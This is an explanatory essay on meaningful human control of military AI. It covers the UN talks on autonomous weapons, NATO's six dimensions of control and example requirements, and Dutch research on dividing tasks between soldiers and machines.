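# Meaningful human control of military AI, from requirements to after-action review

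## What human control and human-systems integration mean

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep enough influence over military AI to meet their legal and moral duties and to answer for the results. It applies to weapons that can pick and strike targets by themselves and to decision-support systems, software that sorts information or proposes actions and leaves the decision to a person. Human-systems integration (HSI) is the practice of designing, testing and sustaining equipment together with the people, training and procedures it depends on. HSI specialists do much of the work of putting meaningful human control into practice.

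Two operators can hold the same post when only one of them has any real say in what happens to a target. Suppose each uses software that has marked a truck as an enemy rocket launcher. The first has ten minutes to open the images behind the marking, notice that they are forty minutes old, ask for a new drone pass and reject the proposal. The second sees a coloured box, a confidence score and a button marked "approve", with eleven more proposals in the queue and no way to query any of them.

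### Where the term came from, and its rivals

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British disarmament organisation. *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* (Project Ploughshares, 2024) credits Article 36's director, Richard Moyes, with coining it. The report makes three demands, which Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, summarises in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a human operator must start the attack by a positive action; and those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Moyes and the researcher Heather Roff later added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent.

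The term spread through talks in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a Group of Governmental Experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years. Many states like the term, but others have objected, some with good reason. Trabucco points out that the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather information, that requiring human approval sacrifices the speed armed forces want from autonomy, and that accountability after the event does not change how the machine behaves. Roff has also grown wary of the term. According to Project Ploughshares, she thinks it has come to imply a physical control that nobody has over weapons in general, and that it can make older and more harmful systems look preferable merely because a person pushes the button. The United States also worries that a strict standard might invite scrutiny of systems it already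 fields, and that human checks might slow its forces against China.

States have produced competing wordings. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a US-sponsored political declaration uses the phrase "appropriate care". Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (2024), a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists five adjectives and nine nouns that people combine in such phrases. The nouns differ in meaning. A commander can exercise "judgment" hours before a launch and never touch the system again, whereas "control" suggests some continuing influence over it, and "involvement" can include an engineer who left the project years earlier.

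The UN drafts have also changed. A November 2024 version, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would have prohibited using these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) said instead that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it. The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats used the last fifteen hours of talks to strike out a requirement for human review before attacks on targets selected by AI. Some requirement survived. In the transcript of that month's preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting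 Parties*, the group's chair listed human judgement and control among the agreed elements, and Russia's delegate added that states should decide for themselves what form the control takes.

In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still asks for "meaningful human control" by name. The law therefore hasn't settled how much control is enough, and engineers who must build systems in the meantime need a description they can use.

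### The NATO group's working description

HFM-330, a research task group under NATO's Science and Technology Organization, studied meaningful human control for four years and published its findings as *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025). The group found broad agreement that armed forces need meaningful human control but little agreement on what it entails, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The group declined to treat control as something a system simply has or lacks.

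In the group's working description, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce, humans have control when they can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI-based system and bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not want, now or later. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An operator may understand the situation but have no time to act, have plenty of time but a display that hides important information, or know what is wrong but have no command that would change it. The mention of later effects is also important because it means the description includes control that people exercise before a mission starts. The group based the description on six dimensions of control developed by an earlier NATO team, and later drafted example system requirements around those dimensions.

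Law and ethics do not appear in the description. A commander could satisfy it and use the resulting control to commit a war crime. This is where "meaningful" comes in. Boardman, in earlier work with a colleague named Butcher, separated meaningful control, which serves legal and ethical obligations, from effective control, which serves performance. Writers on autonomous weapons usually give three reasons for wanting people in control, and these fall on both sides of that line:

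- Law: humanitarian law places its duties on states and people, and someone has to judge whether an attack distinguishes civilians from combatants and keeps expected civilian harm in proportion.
- Ethics: many people find it unacceptable for a machine to settle a question of life and death without a person who answers for it.
- Military effectiveness: forces want systems that are safe to their own side and do what the commander intended.

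The legal, ethical and military reasons for human control often support the same choice, since a weapon that hits the wrong vehicle is unlawful, morally repugnant and militarily useless. They can conflict when a force must act quickly. A force under missile attack may be more effective with less human checking, but the legal and ethical reasons for checking still apply.

Specialists call human control nominal when a person has a place in the process but lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome. The second operator in the example has only nominal control. Boardman and McNeish connect it with the "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a human who absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Nominal control is arguably worse than openly having no human control, because it gives people someone to blame and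 hides the lack of real control.

It also fits poorly with the UN definition. The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) shows how loose the rest of the wording is. It covers weapons and components "operating together", so an analytical engine that feeds a weapon through a network might count as part of the weapon. But if a person has to press "approve" somewhere in the chain, a state could say that the system falls outside the definition, however little that person understands. Targeting aids and autonomous weapons raise much the same question of whether the approval means anything.

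### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers usually describe the human role during a mission by analogy with a control loop. A person "in the loop" must act before the system can take a given step. A person "on the loop" watches the system act by itself and intervenes when necessary, which engineers call supervisory control. When people are "out of the loop", nobody can intervene while the system acts.

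The labels are useful but can mislead. Trabucco's essay for the Modern War Institute begins with an imagined drone that detects an enemy vehicle, predicts that it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operators to authorise a strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left for the best shot. With one second left, having received no answer, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. The operator was on the loop rather than in it, despite the request for authorisation, because the drone could fire without an answer. That left the operator less than fifteen seconds to understand the scene and call off the strike.

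Supervisory control is the dominant model in the research literature, but it cannot work in several common situations. An enemy may jam the communications link, or terrain or weather may break it. A system that defends a ship or base against incoming missiles may have to fire faster than anyone can follow. An operator may have too many drones to watch, or the information may be too plentiful or complex to take in. Tedium is also a problem, as Trabucco notes, because a weapon may loiter for hours before anything happens, and the operator's attention wanders in that time.

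Boardman and McNeish conclude that in such cases control set beforehand may be the only feasible kind. People set limits in advance on place, time, target or behaviour, and the system then acts within them unsupervised. The December 2025 UN draft includes such limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Whether limits set before launch can amount to meaningful control is disputed, but they move the burden to people who work earlier and further from the fighting.

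### What HSI covers

HSI covers more than the screens, seats and button sizes that many people associate with "human factors". The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes it as work that runs from the first operational concept through to operations and aims for the best total performance of the system, people included, at the lowest total cost of ownership. The US Department of Defense divides HSI into domains. Manpower concerns how many people a system needs, and personnel concerns the aptitudes and experience they must have. Training gives them the skills they lack. Human factors engineering fits tasks, displays and controls to human abilities. The remaining domains cover safety and occupational health, and force protection and survivability.

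A control problem can start in any of these. If a programme buys a good interface but assigns one operator to work that needs three, the interface will not make up for the shortage.

Several professions share this work. In a defence programme, human factors engineers and psychologists observe and interview the people who do the job and analyse the decisions it requires. Training specialists, safety engineers and testers use the results, and systems engineers have to integrate them into the whole system. For AI, the National Academies committee wants computer scientists and specialists in organisations to work alongside them. The officials who buy the system also have a large say. In a note posted on the 2026 talks page of UNODA, the UN disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute identifies procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machine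 are to interact.

The committee found that AI developers often skip this work, partly because most AI comes out of research laboratories and consumer products where HSI is not customary. As a warning, it cites a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The clinics' surroundings and working practices caused problems that the developers discovered only in the field. With machine learning, a model that recognises targets in one region may also go wrong in another where the images look slightly different, so the operator has to watch for its errors on top of the original task.

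Situation awareness is one of two ideas that HSI specialists regularly use when they ask whether an operator is in control. It means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. An operator who sees a truck on the screen but does not realise that it is heading for a school has perceived the truck but has not understood the situation or projected what will happen next.

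Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Too much leaves no room for checking the machine, and too little lets attention drift.

### The lifecycle

Umbrello, a philosopher whom Boardman and McNeish cite, argues that control over a system's design is stricter than control during its use, because an operator on the loop may have no idea why the system is behaving as it does. Pressing this argument too far risks what Trabucco calls the problem of many hands, where it becomes harder to say who is accountable for an outcome because developers, planners, commanders and operators all contribute to it. One remedy is to specify who decides what, and when.

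- Requirements: the buyers decide what operators must be able to know, change and stop, in terms that a test can check.
- Design: engineers and HSI specialists decide which tasks go to people and which to the machine, what the interface shows, and which limits users can set.
- Testing: evaluators decide whether trained users keep the intended control under realistic conditions, including when the system works alongside others.
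- Training and mission planning: commanders decide who is competent to use the system, and where, for how long and against what it may act.
- Use: operators and commanders decide whether to rely on the system, restrict it, override it or shut it down.
- After-action review: reviewers decide whether people really had control, and what has to change in the equipment, the training or the rules.

The NATO group's own scheme includes requirements in design and applies law, policy, doctrine and organisational culture to all the stages. A retrained model, a new theatre or a change of policy can send a system back to testing or design, sometimes in the middle of a campaign, and Boardman and McNeish expect such rapid reassessment to be difficult. They are also concerned that people may adequately control each of several systems working together and still lose control of the combination.

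## Writing requirements: the NATO group's six dimensions of control

A contract that demands only "meaningful human control" gives the engineers building a military system nothing to test against. HFM-330, the NATO research group, tried to solve this by turning the six dimensions of control into example requirements. The group's report is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

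Boardman and Butcher wrote up the dimensions in 2019 for the NATO team that preceded HFM-330. According to Boardman and McNeish, that earlier work described human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that "enable the best possible operational outcomes". HFM-330, whose members came from seven countries, described it in terms of bringing about a wanted effect or preventing an unwanted one. This is easier to test, because a tester can check whether an operator managed to stop a particular launch, but nobody can prove that an outcome was the best possible.

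### The six dimensions

A hypothetical system guards an airfield against small drones. Its software monitors radar and camera feeds, raises an alert when it classifies an object as hostile, and launches an interceptor 40 seconds later unless the operator forbids it.

Freedom of choice is the degree to which the operator can pick from all the possible courses of action. An operator who can only allow or forbid the launch has less freedom than one who can also delay it, turn a second camera on the object or send a patrol to look for whoever is flying the object. Few people have every possible option at work, so this dimension is better treated as a matter of degree.

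The ability to affect the system's behaviour depends on what the controls do. It includes giving commands during the mission and setting limits in advance, such as a ban on interceptions above the main road. A stop command that works only until launch gives the operator less influence than one that can also steer the interceptor away in flight. A menu with five options is of little use if the link to the launcher loses half the commands.

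Time is the third dimension. The operator needs enough of it to take in the information, reach a decision and change what the system does. The available time is easy to measure, but how much is enough depends on how much thought the decision deserves.

The operator has to understand the situation accurately enough to make an informed choice. The airfield operator may know only that a drone is approaching, or may also know that it is descending towards the fuel store, or that it belongs to a farmer who sprays the next field every Tuesday.

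Understanding of the system means knowing where its information comes from, how good that information is and why the software makes its recommendations. If fog blocks the cameras' view, the software may be classifying objects by radar alone, and an operator who doesn't know this will trust its alerts too much. No operator could follow every calculation in a neural network, so each programme has to work out which facts about the system its operators need to know.

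The last dimension is the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances and how its surroundings will affect it. An operator might know what the software does with one drone in clear weather, but not what it would do with a flock of geese or with false radar signals from an enemy. Prediction matters most when people set limits beforehand, because they will not be there to correct the system's behaviour.

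The six dimensions resemble the conditions philosophers set for holding a person responsible for something. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) connects control with two of these conditions: the person must know enough about what is going on and be free enough to do something about it. Understanding and prediction belong to the knowledge condition, choice and influence belong to the freedom condition, and meeting either condition takes time.

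The dimensions also conflict with each other. A screen that explains each classification improves the operator's understanding of the system but takes up seconds of the operator's time. Boardman and McNeish offer no formula for combining the six dimensions into one score. An average would mislead, because an operator who understands everything but has no working stop command has no control.

Control also falls unevenly as machines take over more of the work. In earlier research on cars, Flemisch's team described an "unsafe valley" between vehicles that steer and brake but need the driver's full attention and vehicles that can drive themselves in some conditions. They put Tesla's Autopilot in this valley. The driver of such a car has little to do but must be ready to take over completely, which may make the car harder to control than either a simpler or a more capable one.

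### Who exercises control, and when

The dimensions describe what a person can do at a given moment, but other people decide, often years earlier, whether that person will be able to do it. HFM-330's lifecycle, which draws on the national approaches of the group's members, therefore starts with design and ends with a debrief where users can report any loss of control.

Boardman and McNeish want project teams to treat the loss of human involvement as a risk in its own right during design, and to review the division of tasks regularly as usability results come in. Testers should then check whether the human role suits every intended use, not only whether the product matches its specification. Before a deployment, operators and commanders train and take tests on the system for that particular theatre. During the mission, they can still vary how much the system does by itself.

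Each stage can lengthen or shorten the airfield operator's 40 seconds. Designers largely determine the figure when they choose the radar's range. A commander can later shorten the useful time by putting the radar behind a hill or giving the operator a second job, even if the software stays the same.

Britain had already submitted a diagram on the same subject to the UN experts on autonomous weapons in 2020. Specialists call it the "sunrise" diagram. Its inner layer shows six stages in a weapon's life, the middle layer shows example activities at each stage, and the outer layer shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. It also includes the targeting cycle, the steps a force follows to choose and attack targets. Its "touchpoints" are places where people can exert control or enable others to do so.

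The British diagram is useful for finding people whom a programme has forgotten. But it does not measure how much influence each touchpoint has, so a state could list dozens of touchpoints for a weapon whose operator has only nominal control.

Verdiesen, a researcher on autonomous weapons, and her colleagues proposed a grid instead. It has three layers (governance, socio-technical and technical) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). The socio-technical layer concerns the people, procedures and organisations around the machine. Boardman and McNeish filled the grid with examples, some of which appear here:

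| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review of the weapon | Rules of engagement; legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of whether policy worked |
| Socio-technical | Training; division of tasks | Operating procedures; records of who is responsible | Analysis of critical incidents |
| Technical | System requirements; testing | Limits for the mission; monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Retraining on data from the field |

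Boardman and McNeish think the framework from Verdiesen's team may be the most comprehensive in the research literature. The team designed it for autonomous weapons, but its categories are not specific to them. A planner can apply it to a system's whole life or to a single operation.

System requirements occupy only one of the grid's nine cells. Even excellent requirements leave much to lawyers, trainers and commanders, any of whom can undo the engineers' work. NATO's lifecycle is probably more convenient for running a project because it follows the order in which people do things, but the grid is better for finding gaps. For example, a programme with all its safeguards in the left-hand column has no plan for an enemy who behaves unexpectedly. None of these schemes specifies how much control is enough.

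### The bow-tie model and the 17 methods

HFM-330's report also contains a "holistic bowtie model", which GovConExec describes as linking human-machine systems, organisations and societies with larger systems such as Earth and space. Flemisch and colleagues build up a model of this kind in their chapter. Six of the chapter's ten authors belonged to HFM-330.

The bow-tie diagram comes from accident analysis, particularly in the chemical industry. Safety engineers put a hazardous event at the knot, what leads up to it on the left, and its consequences and the ways to limit them on the right. Flemisch and colleagues want designers to use the same diagram in advance, with any critical situation at the knot. In the airfield case, the alert would be at the knot.

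The NATO group defines control of a situation as having enough influence on it that it develops, or stays, as the controlling agent prefers. The agent perceives the situation, acts on it, perceives the result and acts again. To divide this loop more finely, the group borrows four steps from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military consultant: observe, orient, decide and act.

Both an action and a decision not to act can turn out to be correct or false, though often people can judge this only in hindsight. Shooting down an air ambulance's delivery drone would be a false action, and letting an enemy drone through would be a false non-action. An airfield operator who approves every interceptor launch will never let an enemy drone through, which is one reason a tester can learn little about human control from a high interception rate.

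Flemisch and colleagues then add more agents. The machine runs its own loop alongside the human one, often much faster, and they warn that people may be tempted to follow its lead. They place the human-machine pair within the larger combination of systems it belongs to, then within organisations, societies, the planet and finally space. Physical, cognitive, ethical and legal layers cut across all of these.

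The intermediate levels of the model matter, even if including space in a model of an operator's decisions may seem excessive. On 6 May 2010, large numbers of automated trading programs, together with other factors, caused a sudden stock market crash. A firm might have had a working off switch for its own program and still have had no control over how all the programs behaved together. Regulators later added rules for the whole market.

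Prior control belongs on the left side of the bow tie. Flemisch and colleagues contrast it with direct control, in which someone can respond to events as they happen. Their example is the White House Situation Room during the operation against Osama bin Laden, when the president could have aborted the mission. Rules of engagement are a form of prior control. People write them and train soldiers in them or build them into machines, and a court may examine the result.

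People can be responsible for an outcome because of control they had earlier, even when nobody can act at the decisive moment. Flemisch and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who is too drunk to avoid a crash. The driver is still to blame because they chose to drink knowing they would be driving. A commander who releases a weapon into an area that it cannot handle is in a similar position.

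But responsibility for a choice does not guarantee control over what follows. The longer the gap between the choice and its outcome, and the more complex the systems, the less predictable the outcome becomes. At some point, most people would no longer call the arrangement effective or meaningful control. Flemisch and colleagues give no figure for that point, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate the tipping points of such human-machine systems. People can therefore use the bow tie to organise their thinking, but not to determine whether a given system is under control.

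NATO's report classifies control in a similar way, by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. According to Nordic Defence Sector, it then offers 17 potential methods for securing control, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The bow-tie model is meant to show readers how methods at different levels affect one another. For example, an awareness measure applies to the operator at the knot, while organisational training takes effect earlier and applies to many operators at once.

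The group found no universal solution and does not present the 17 methods as a checklist. It recommends that designers involve the people with a stake in the system from the start, and hopes other researchers will develop the methods further.

### From dimensions to "SHALL"

Engineers write "shall" in a specification to mark what the product must do. According to Boardman and McNeish, designers plan the system's architecture around these statements, engineers check the assembled parts against them, customers refer to them when deciding whether to accept the product, and technical teams use them to communicate.

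HFM-330 drafted nine example requirements. Seven contain a phrase in square brackets, such as "[sufficient time]", which a programme must replace with something measurable. The table gives shortened versions of these seven, each with an invented replacement for the airfield system.

| Dimension | The system SHALL provide | Invented criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | [sufficient freedom of choice] for trained people to affect its behaviour | On every alert the operator can allow, forbid or delay the launch, or call up another camera |
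| Ability to affect behaviour | [sufficient functionality] for the same purpose | A single command stops the launch in at least 999 of 1,000 trials |
| Time | [sufficient time] to understand, predict, decide and act | The operator can finish within 40 seconds of an alert, even when two arrive together |
| Understanding of the situation | information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture of present and likely future events | Operators correctly answer 90% of questions about the object during simulator trials |
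| Understanding of the system | information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture of the system's state | Operators notice a failed camera within 10 seconds in 19 of 20 trials |
| Ability to predict | information to foresee its behaviour with [sufficient accuracy] | Operators correctly foresee the software's response in 9 of 10 unfamiliar scenarios |

Two drafts have no brackets. One requires that trained people be able to restrict the system's effects, for example by time, area or permitted action. The other requires suitable training environments in which personnel can learn what the system can and cannot do. An inspector can at least check whether these things exist, though people could disagree about what counts as "suitable". The situation row in the table combines two drafts, one for the present and one for a future period when the system will act without supervision.

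Nearly every draft refers to "appropriately trained human(s)", which has two consequences that a buyer could easily miss. If operators fail a trial, the manufacturer can argue that the training was at fault, unless the contract also fixes how much training they receive. The optional plural also lets a programme meet a requirement by adding staff, which may be sensible but must be included in the manpower plan.

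The understanding requirements also oblige the system only to provide information that allows people to understand. A manufacturer could put every relevant fact on a crowded screen and claim to have complied. Boardman and McNeish expect many acceptance tests to measure how both real users and the system perform in live or simulated conditions. Without such trials, a system could meet the requirements because of what its screen shows, even if the operator didn't understand it.

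### Filling the time bracket

The airfield system shows how a programme could work out one threshold. All the figures are invented. An alert allows 40 seconds before launch, and trials with trained operators produce these times:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Perceive the alert and find the object | 8 |
| Understand what it is and what it is doing | 12 |
| Decide | 10 |
| Act, including the delay on the link | 6 |
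| Total | 36 |

An operator handling one alert finishes with four seconds to spare. But drones often come in groups, so the requirement in the table includes two simultaneous alerts. One operator fails this requirement, because work on the second object starts only when the first is finished, at 36 seconds, and ends at 72, which is 32 seconds too late.

The design would still fail if the tasks overlapped a little. Even if the last six seconds were all link delay, so that the operator could turn to the other object after 30 seconds, the work would end at 66 seconds.

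By the same arithmetic, one operator can handle two alerts only if they arrive at least 32 seconds apart. At that spacing, the operator finishes the second alert at 72 seconds, exactly at its deadline. Alerts in a steady stream must be at least 36 seconds apart, because the operator can use the four spare seconds only once.

The programme could now meet the time requirement in several ways. It could assign an operator to each object, with a rule for who takes which. It could detect drones early enough to allow 72 seconds. Or it could hold back the other interceptor until the operator has reviewed the alert, and accept that a hostile drone might get through. Halving the time per alert to 20 seconds would also meet the requirement, but perceiving and understanding alone take 20 seconds, so that design would probably fail the requirements for understanding.

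An operator who meets the deadline on average can still miss it often. Suppose the total time per alert averages 36 seconds and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four seconds. The 40-second deadline is then one standard deviation above the average, so the operator would miss it on about 16 of every 100 alerts, even when they arrive one at a time. To finish 95 in 100 on time, the operator would need to average about 33 seconds. A usable requirement therefore has to specify the success rate and the number of simultaneous alerts as well as the deadline.

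### The objection that the thresholds are blank

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that meaningful human control is a poor tool for making law or policy because it is ambiguous and has no unifying theory. Several states have raised the same concern at the UN. The bracketed terms seem to support it. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is, among other things, unambiguous and "testable or measurable". By that definition, a sentence containing "[sufficient time]" is not yet a requirement, and it replaces the problem of defining "meaningful" with the problem of defining "sufficient".

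Boardman and McNeish reply that each project has to do its own analysis, fill in the criteria and devise the acceptance tests, because the right figures depend on what the system is for, where it will operate, what threatens it, how fast events move and what harm it could do. This is a good answer as far as engineering goes. Forty seconds may be plenty for an airfield with a long-range radar and impossible for a ship under missile attack, so a single NATO figure would not suit both. The six dimensions still give a programme a list of things to measure, which the phrase "meaningful human control" did not.

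The answer works less well for the legal and moral part, because trials of how long operators take to decide cannot establish what a decision ought to involve. In the airfield example, deciding took 10 seconds. If the force's lawyers concluded that operators must also check for people beneath the flight path, and this took another 10 seconds, the total would rise to 46 seconds and the system would fail even with a single alert. The table's figure for deciding therefore depends on where the disputed threshold between human control and meaningful human control is set.

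If each programme chooses its own figures, a project that is late and over budget could also be tempted to set "sufficient" at whatever its system already achieves, and two allies could certify meaningful control to very different standards. Better measurement would help, but it is still some way off. NATO's summary of the symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper recommends further work on "robust evaluation metrics" for human control. Meanwhile, a buyer can fix the figures before the trials begin and have lawyers and experienced operators record the reasons for each one.

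## Design: dividing the work and setting limits in advance

Requirements specify what operators must be able to know, change and stop. Engineers must then decide which tasks go to people and which to the machine, a step called function allocation. TNO, a research institute that works for the Dutch defence ministry, has published several methods for this, some with researchers in Australia. Allocation is easiest when somebody can watch the system during the mission. When nobody can, designers have to rely on limits set in advance, and people disagree about whether such limits amount to human control.

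### Function allocation step by step

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) sets out TNO's approach, which starts from the rule that only people should make moral decisions. The paper counts a decision as moral if it affects human values, including privacy and safety as well as life. Machines may carry out moral decisions that a person has already made and do any work that raises no moral question.

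One of their examples is a drone that surveys an area at low altitude and may come across civilians. With a few invented details, this example can illustrate each step of the method.

The designers begin with task analysis. They work with people who know the job to break the mission into tasks: planning the route, flying it, choosing an altitude, taking pictures, recognising what is in them and reporting back. For each task they ask who decides, when, with what information and under how much time pressure. They also write scenarios in which something goes wrong, such as the radio link failing or people turning up in an area that the planners thought was empty.

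Next, the designers look for decisions that carry moral weight. They list the values at stake, go through the scenarios with soldiers, ethicists and people who can speak for civilians, and note each point where two values conflict. For example, flying lower gives better pictures but intrudes more on anyone below, so choosing the altitude is a moral decision when civilians are present and a purely technical one over an empty field.

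Then they assign each task to a person or the machine. The machine can navigate and take pictures, while a person decides how low to fly over civilians. Noticing the civilians is harder to assign. If a person does it, they must watch hours of dull video. If software does it and misses a family in a courtyard, nobody will know there was a decision to make. Van Diggelen and colleagues' designs include both arrangements.

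They also admit that the line between carrying out a decision and making one is blurred. A guided torpedo only carries out the decision of the crew that fired it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship has a little more room for interpretation, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has much more. Experts have to judge case by case when the machine has started to decide.

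The last step is to check the handovers. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres a second, and an operator who is busy with something else needs 20 seconds to understand the scene on the screen. The drone will have flown 300 metres by then, perhaps across the whole village. The designers could fix this by making the drone climb whenever it detects people and stay high until the operator decides. If they skip this check, they may give the operator a duty that nobody could perform, and the operator will be blamed when something goes wrong.

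### Five patterns of control

Designers can start from a team design pattern, which is a reusable way of dividing work between people and machines. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns that can provide meaningful human control under the right conditions.

| Pattern | How people exercise control | Conditions |
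|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | One operator steers or supervises the machine while it acts | Good situation awareness, a reliable link and enough time to react |
| Distributed real-time control | Several people share the work | Together they have the whole picture, and they communicate well |
| Prior control | A person specifies the machine's actions, and it later carries them out alone | A predictable environment, and a person who can foresee the moral risks |
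| Goal-based control | A person sets a goal, and the machine chooses the actions | The same as for prior control, and the person also understands how the machine turns goals into actions |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machine coordinate when necessary and work separately in between | Justified trust built up over time, a machine that can work as a team member, and a person who stays ready to act |

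The Reaper, a large armed drone, is an example of distributed control. A pilot and a sensor operator sit together at a ground station, and a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst often join them remotely. No member needs to know everything, but at least one must know each important fact and pass it on.

Prior control requires a different mental skill. Situation awareness includes predicting what will happen next, but usually only in the near future, such as where a moving truck is going. Someone who instructs a machine hours ahead has to imagine situations that have not begun to develop. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this anticipatory awareness and acknowledge that researchers know far less about it. Design can make the task easier. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles in search of enemy radars and dives onto one that matches a given signature. It searches for at most two hours,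 so its user has to predict only that far ahead, and its makers did not intend it for cities.

Goal-based control is even harder. The authors illustrate it with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 fictional film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt people. To control such a drone, a user would have to know how it treats bystanders, lookalikes and partly hidden faces. The authors doubt that any user could, so they judge the weapon insufficiently controllable. They also considered human-machine teaming not yet feasible, although they based that judgement on the language models of 2024.

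They advise designers to use the simplest pattern that will work. Designers should move down the table only for a compelling reason, such as events too fast for people, a need for radio silence, poor communications or too many machines to supervise. Each move makes the system harder to build and test, and makes it harder to determine who is responsible. The authors concede that the list is somewhat arbitrary. They classify control by what people control, when they control it and who they are, with three options for each, which gives 27 combinations. They picked the five that best represent the military systems under debate.

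### One drone flight under two patterns

Under real-time control, the surveillance drone flies its route at low altitude while an operator watches. When civilians come into view, the operator takes over and decides whether a thorough inspection justifies the intrusion. If not, the operator sends the drone higher. The operator can see these particular people and what they are doing, but may have only seconds to decide and can do nothing if the link fails.

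Under prior control, somebody makes the same decision before take-off by forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians. This leaves time to consult a lawyer or someone who knows the area, and the drone needs no communications link. But the decision depends on a forecast. In another version of the flight, a person at a base plots a route over a village that avoids its sacred buildings, but the drone then encounters a funeral procession, which its instructions don't cover. Van Diggelen and colleagues regard this as an error of anticipation that could cause people to lose meaningful control.

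Broad limits cover more unforeseen situations than narrow ones, but they depend more on the machine's perception, which is often the part that people trust least. A fixed route around certain buildings requires no judgement from the machine, but it would not protect mourners in a funeral procession. A ban on low flight over civilians would protect them if the software recognised the procession as a group of civilians.

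Designers can also combine the patterns. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues recommend that people make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and reserve real-time control for late adjustments. For the drone, this would mean a default ban on low flight that an operator could lift or tighten whenever the link was working.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

That chapter also reports a trial with soldiers. The researchers imagined an unarmed, dog-shaped robot with the abilities they expected in about eight years, and wrote a scenario in which an explosion has damaged a block of flats in the fictitious country of Maresland. One team has to rescue victims, while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

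Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality on a treadmill. The researchers had prepared situations in which the robot worked within sight, worked out of sight, searched a house, helped sort casualties by urgency, or lost its network connection. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values they thought important in such a mission.

Several soldiers said they valued human control but did not want to have to approve many of the robot's activities. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was friendly. In response, the researchers added requirements to limit communication and help soldiers keep track of the robots. They also suggested that more prior control could reduce the workload.

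In the workshop, the soldiers wanted robots to have a supporting role and people to remain responsible. They thought human perception and judgement were still critical for sorting casualties. One objection was that the robot's camera sits 70 centimetres above the ground, so it could miss a victim whom a standing person would see from 180 centimetres.

This was a useful way to find faults in an early design, but it is weak evidence about control. The sample was tiny, the chapter gives no scores, and the researchers had not yet assigned any team design patterns, so they could not compare them. They mostly recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, which can be more than they actually had. The chapter also proposes measuring whether people had the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well, and whether they afterwards found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

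### TNO's feedback loop

Even a good allocation can become outdated when the enemy, the software or the law changes. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, therefore want people to keep revising it. They arrange the work in four nested loops: governance, design, development and operation. Decisions in the outer loops constrain the inner ones, and people use experience from the inner loops to revise those decisions.

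Their example is a base in a city where suicide attackers drive cars full of explosives at the gate. The commander authorises remotely activated rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle inside a defined zone once a guard gives the order. The base is cramped, so its own personnel may be in the zone. In the governance loop, lawyers review the weapon and officials set the rules for it. In the design loop, HSI specialists, engineers and users divide the tasks and specify what the guard must see. Developers then build the system, train the people and check that both behave as intended. In operation, the guards use the guns and report what happens. After a near miss, the force might retrain the guards, change the display or reconsider whether to permit the guns.

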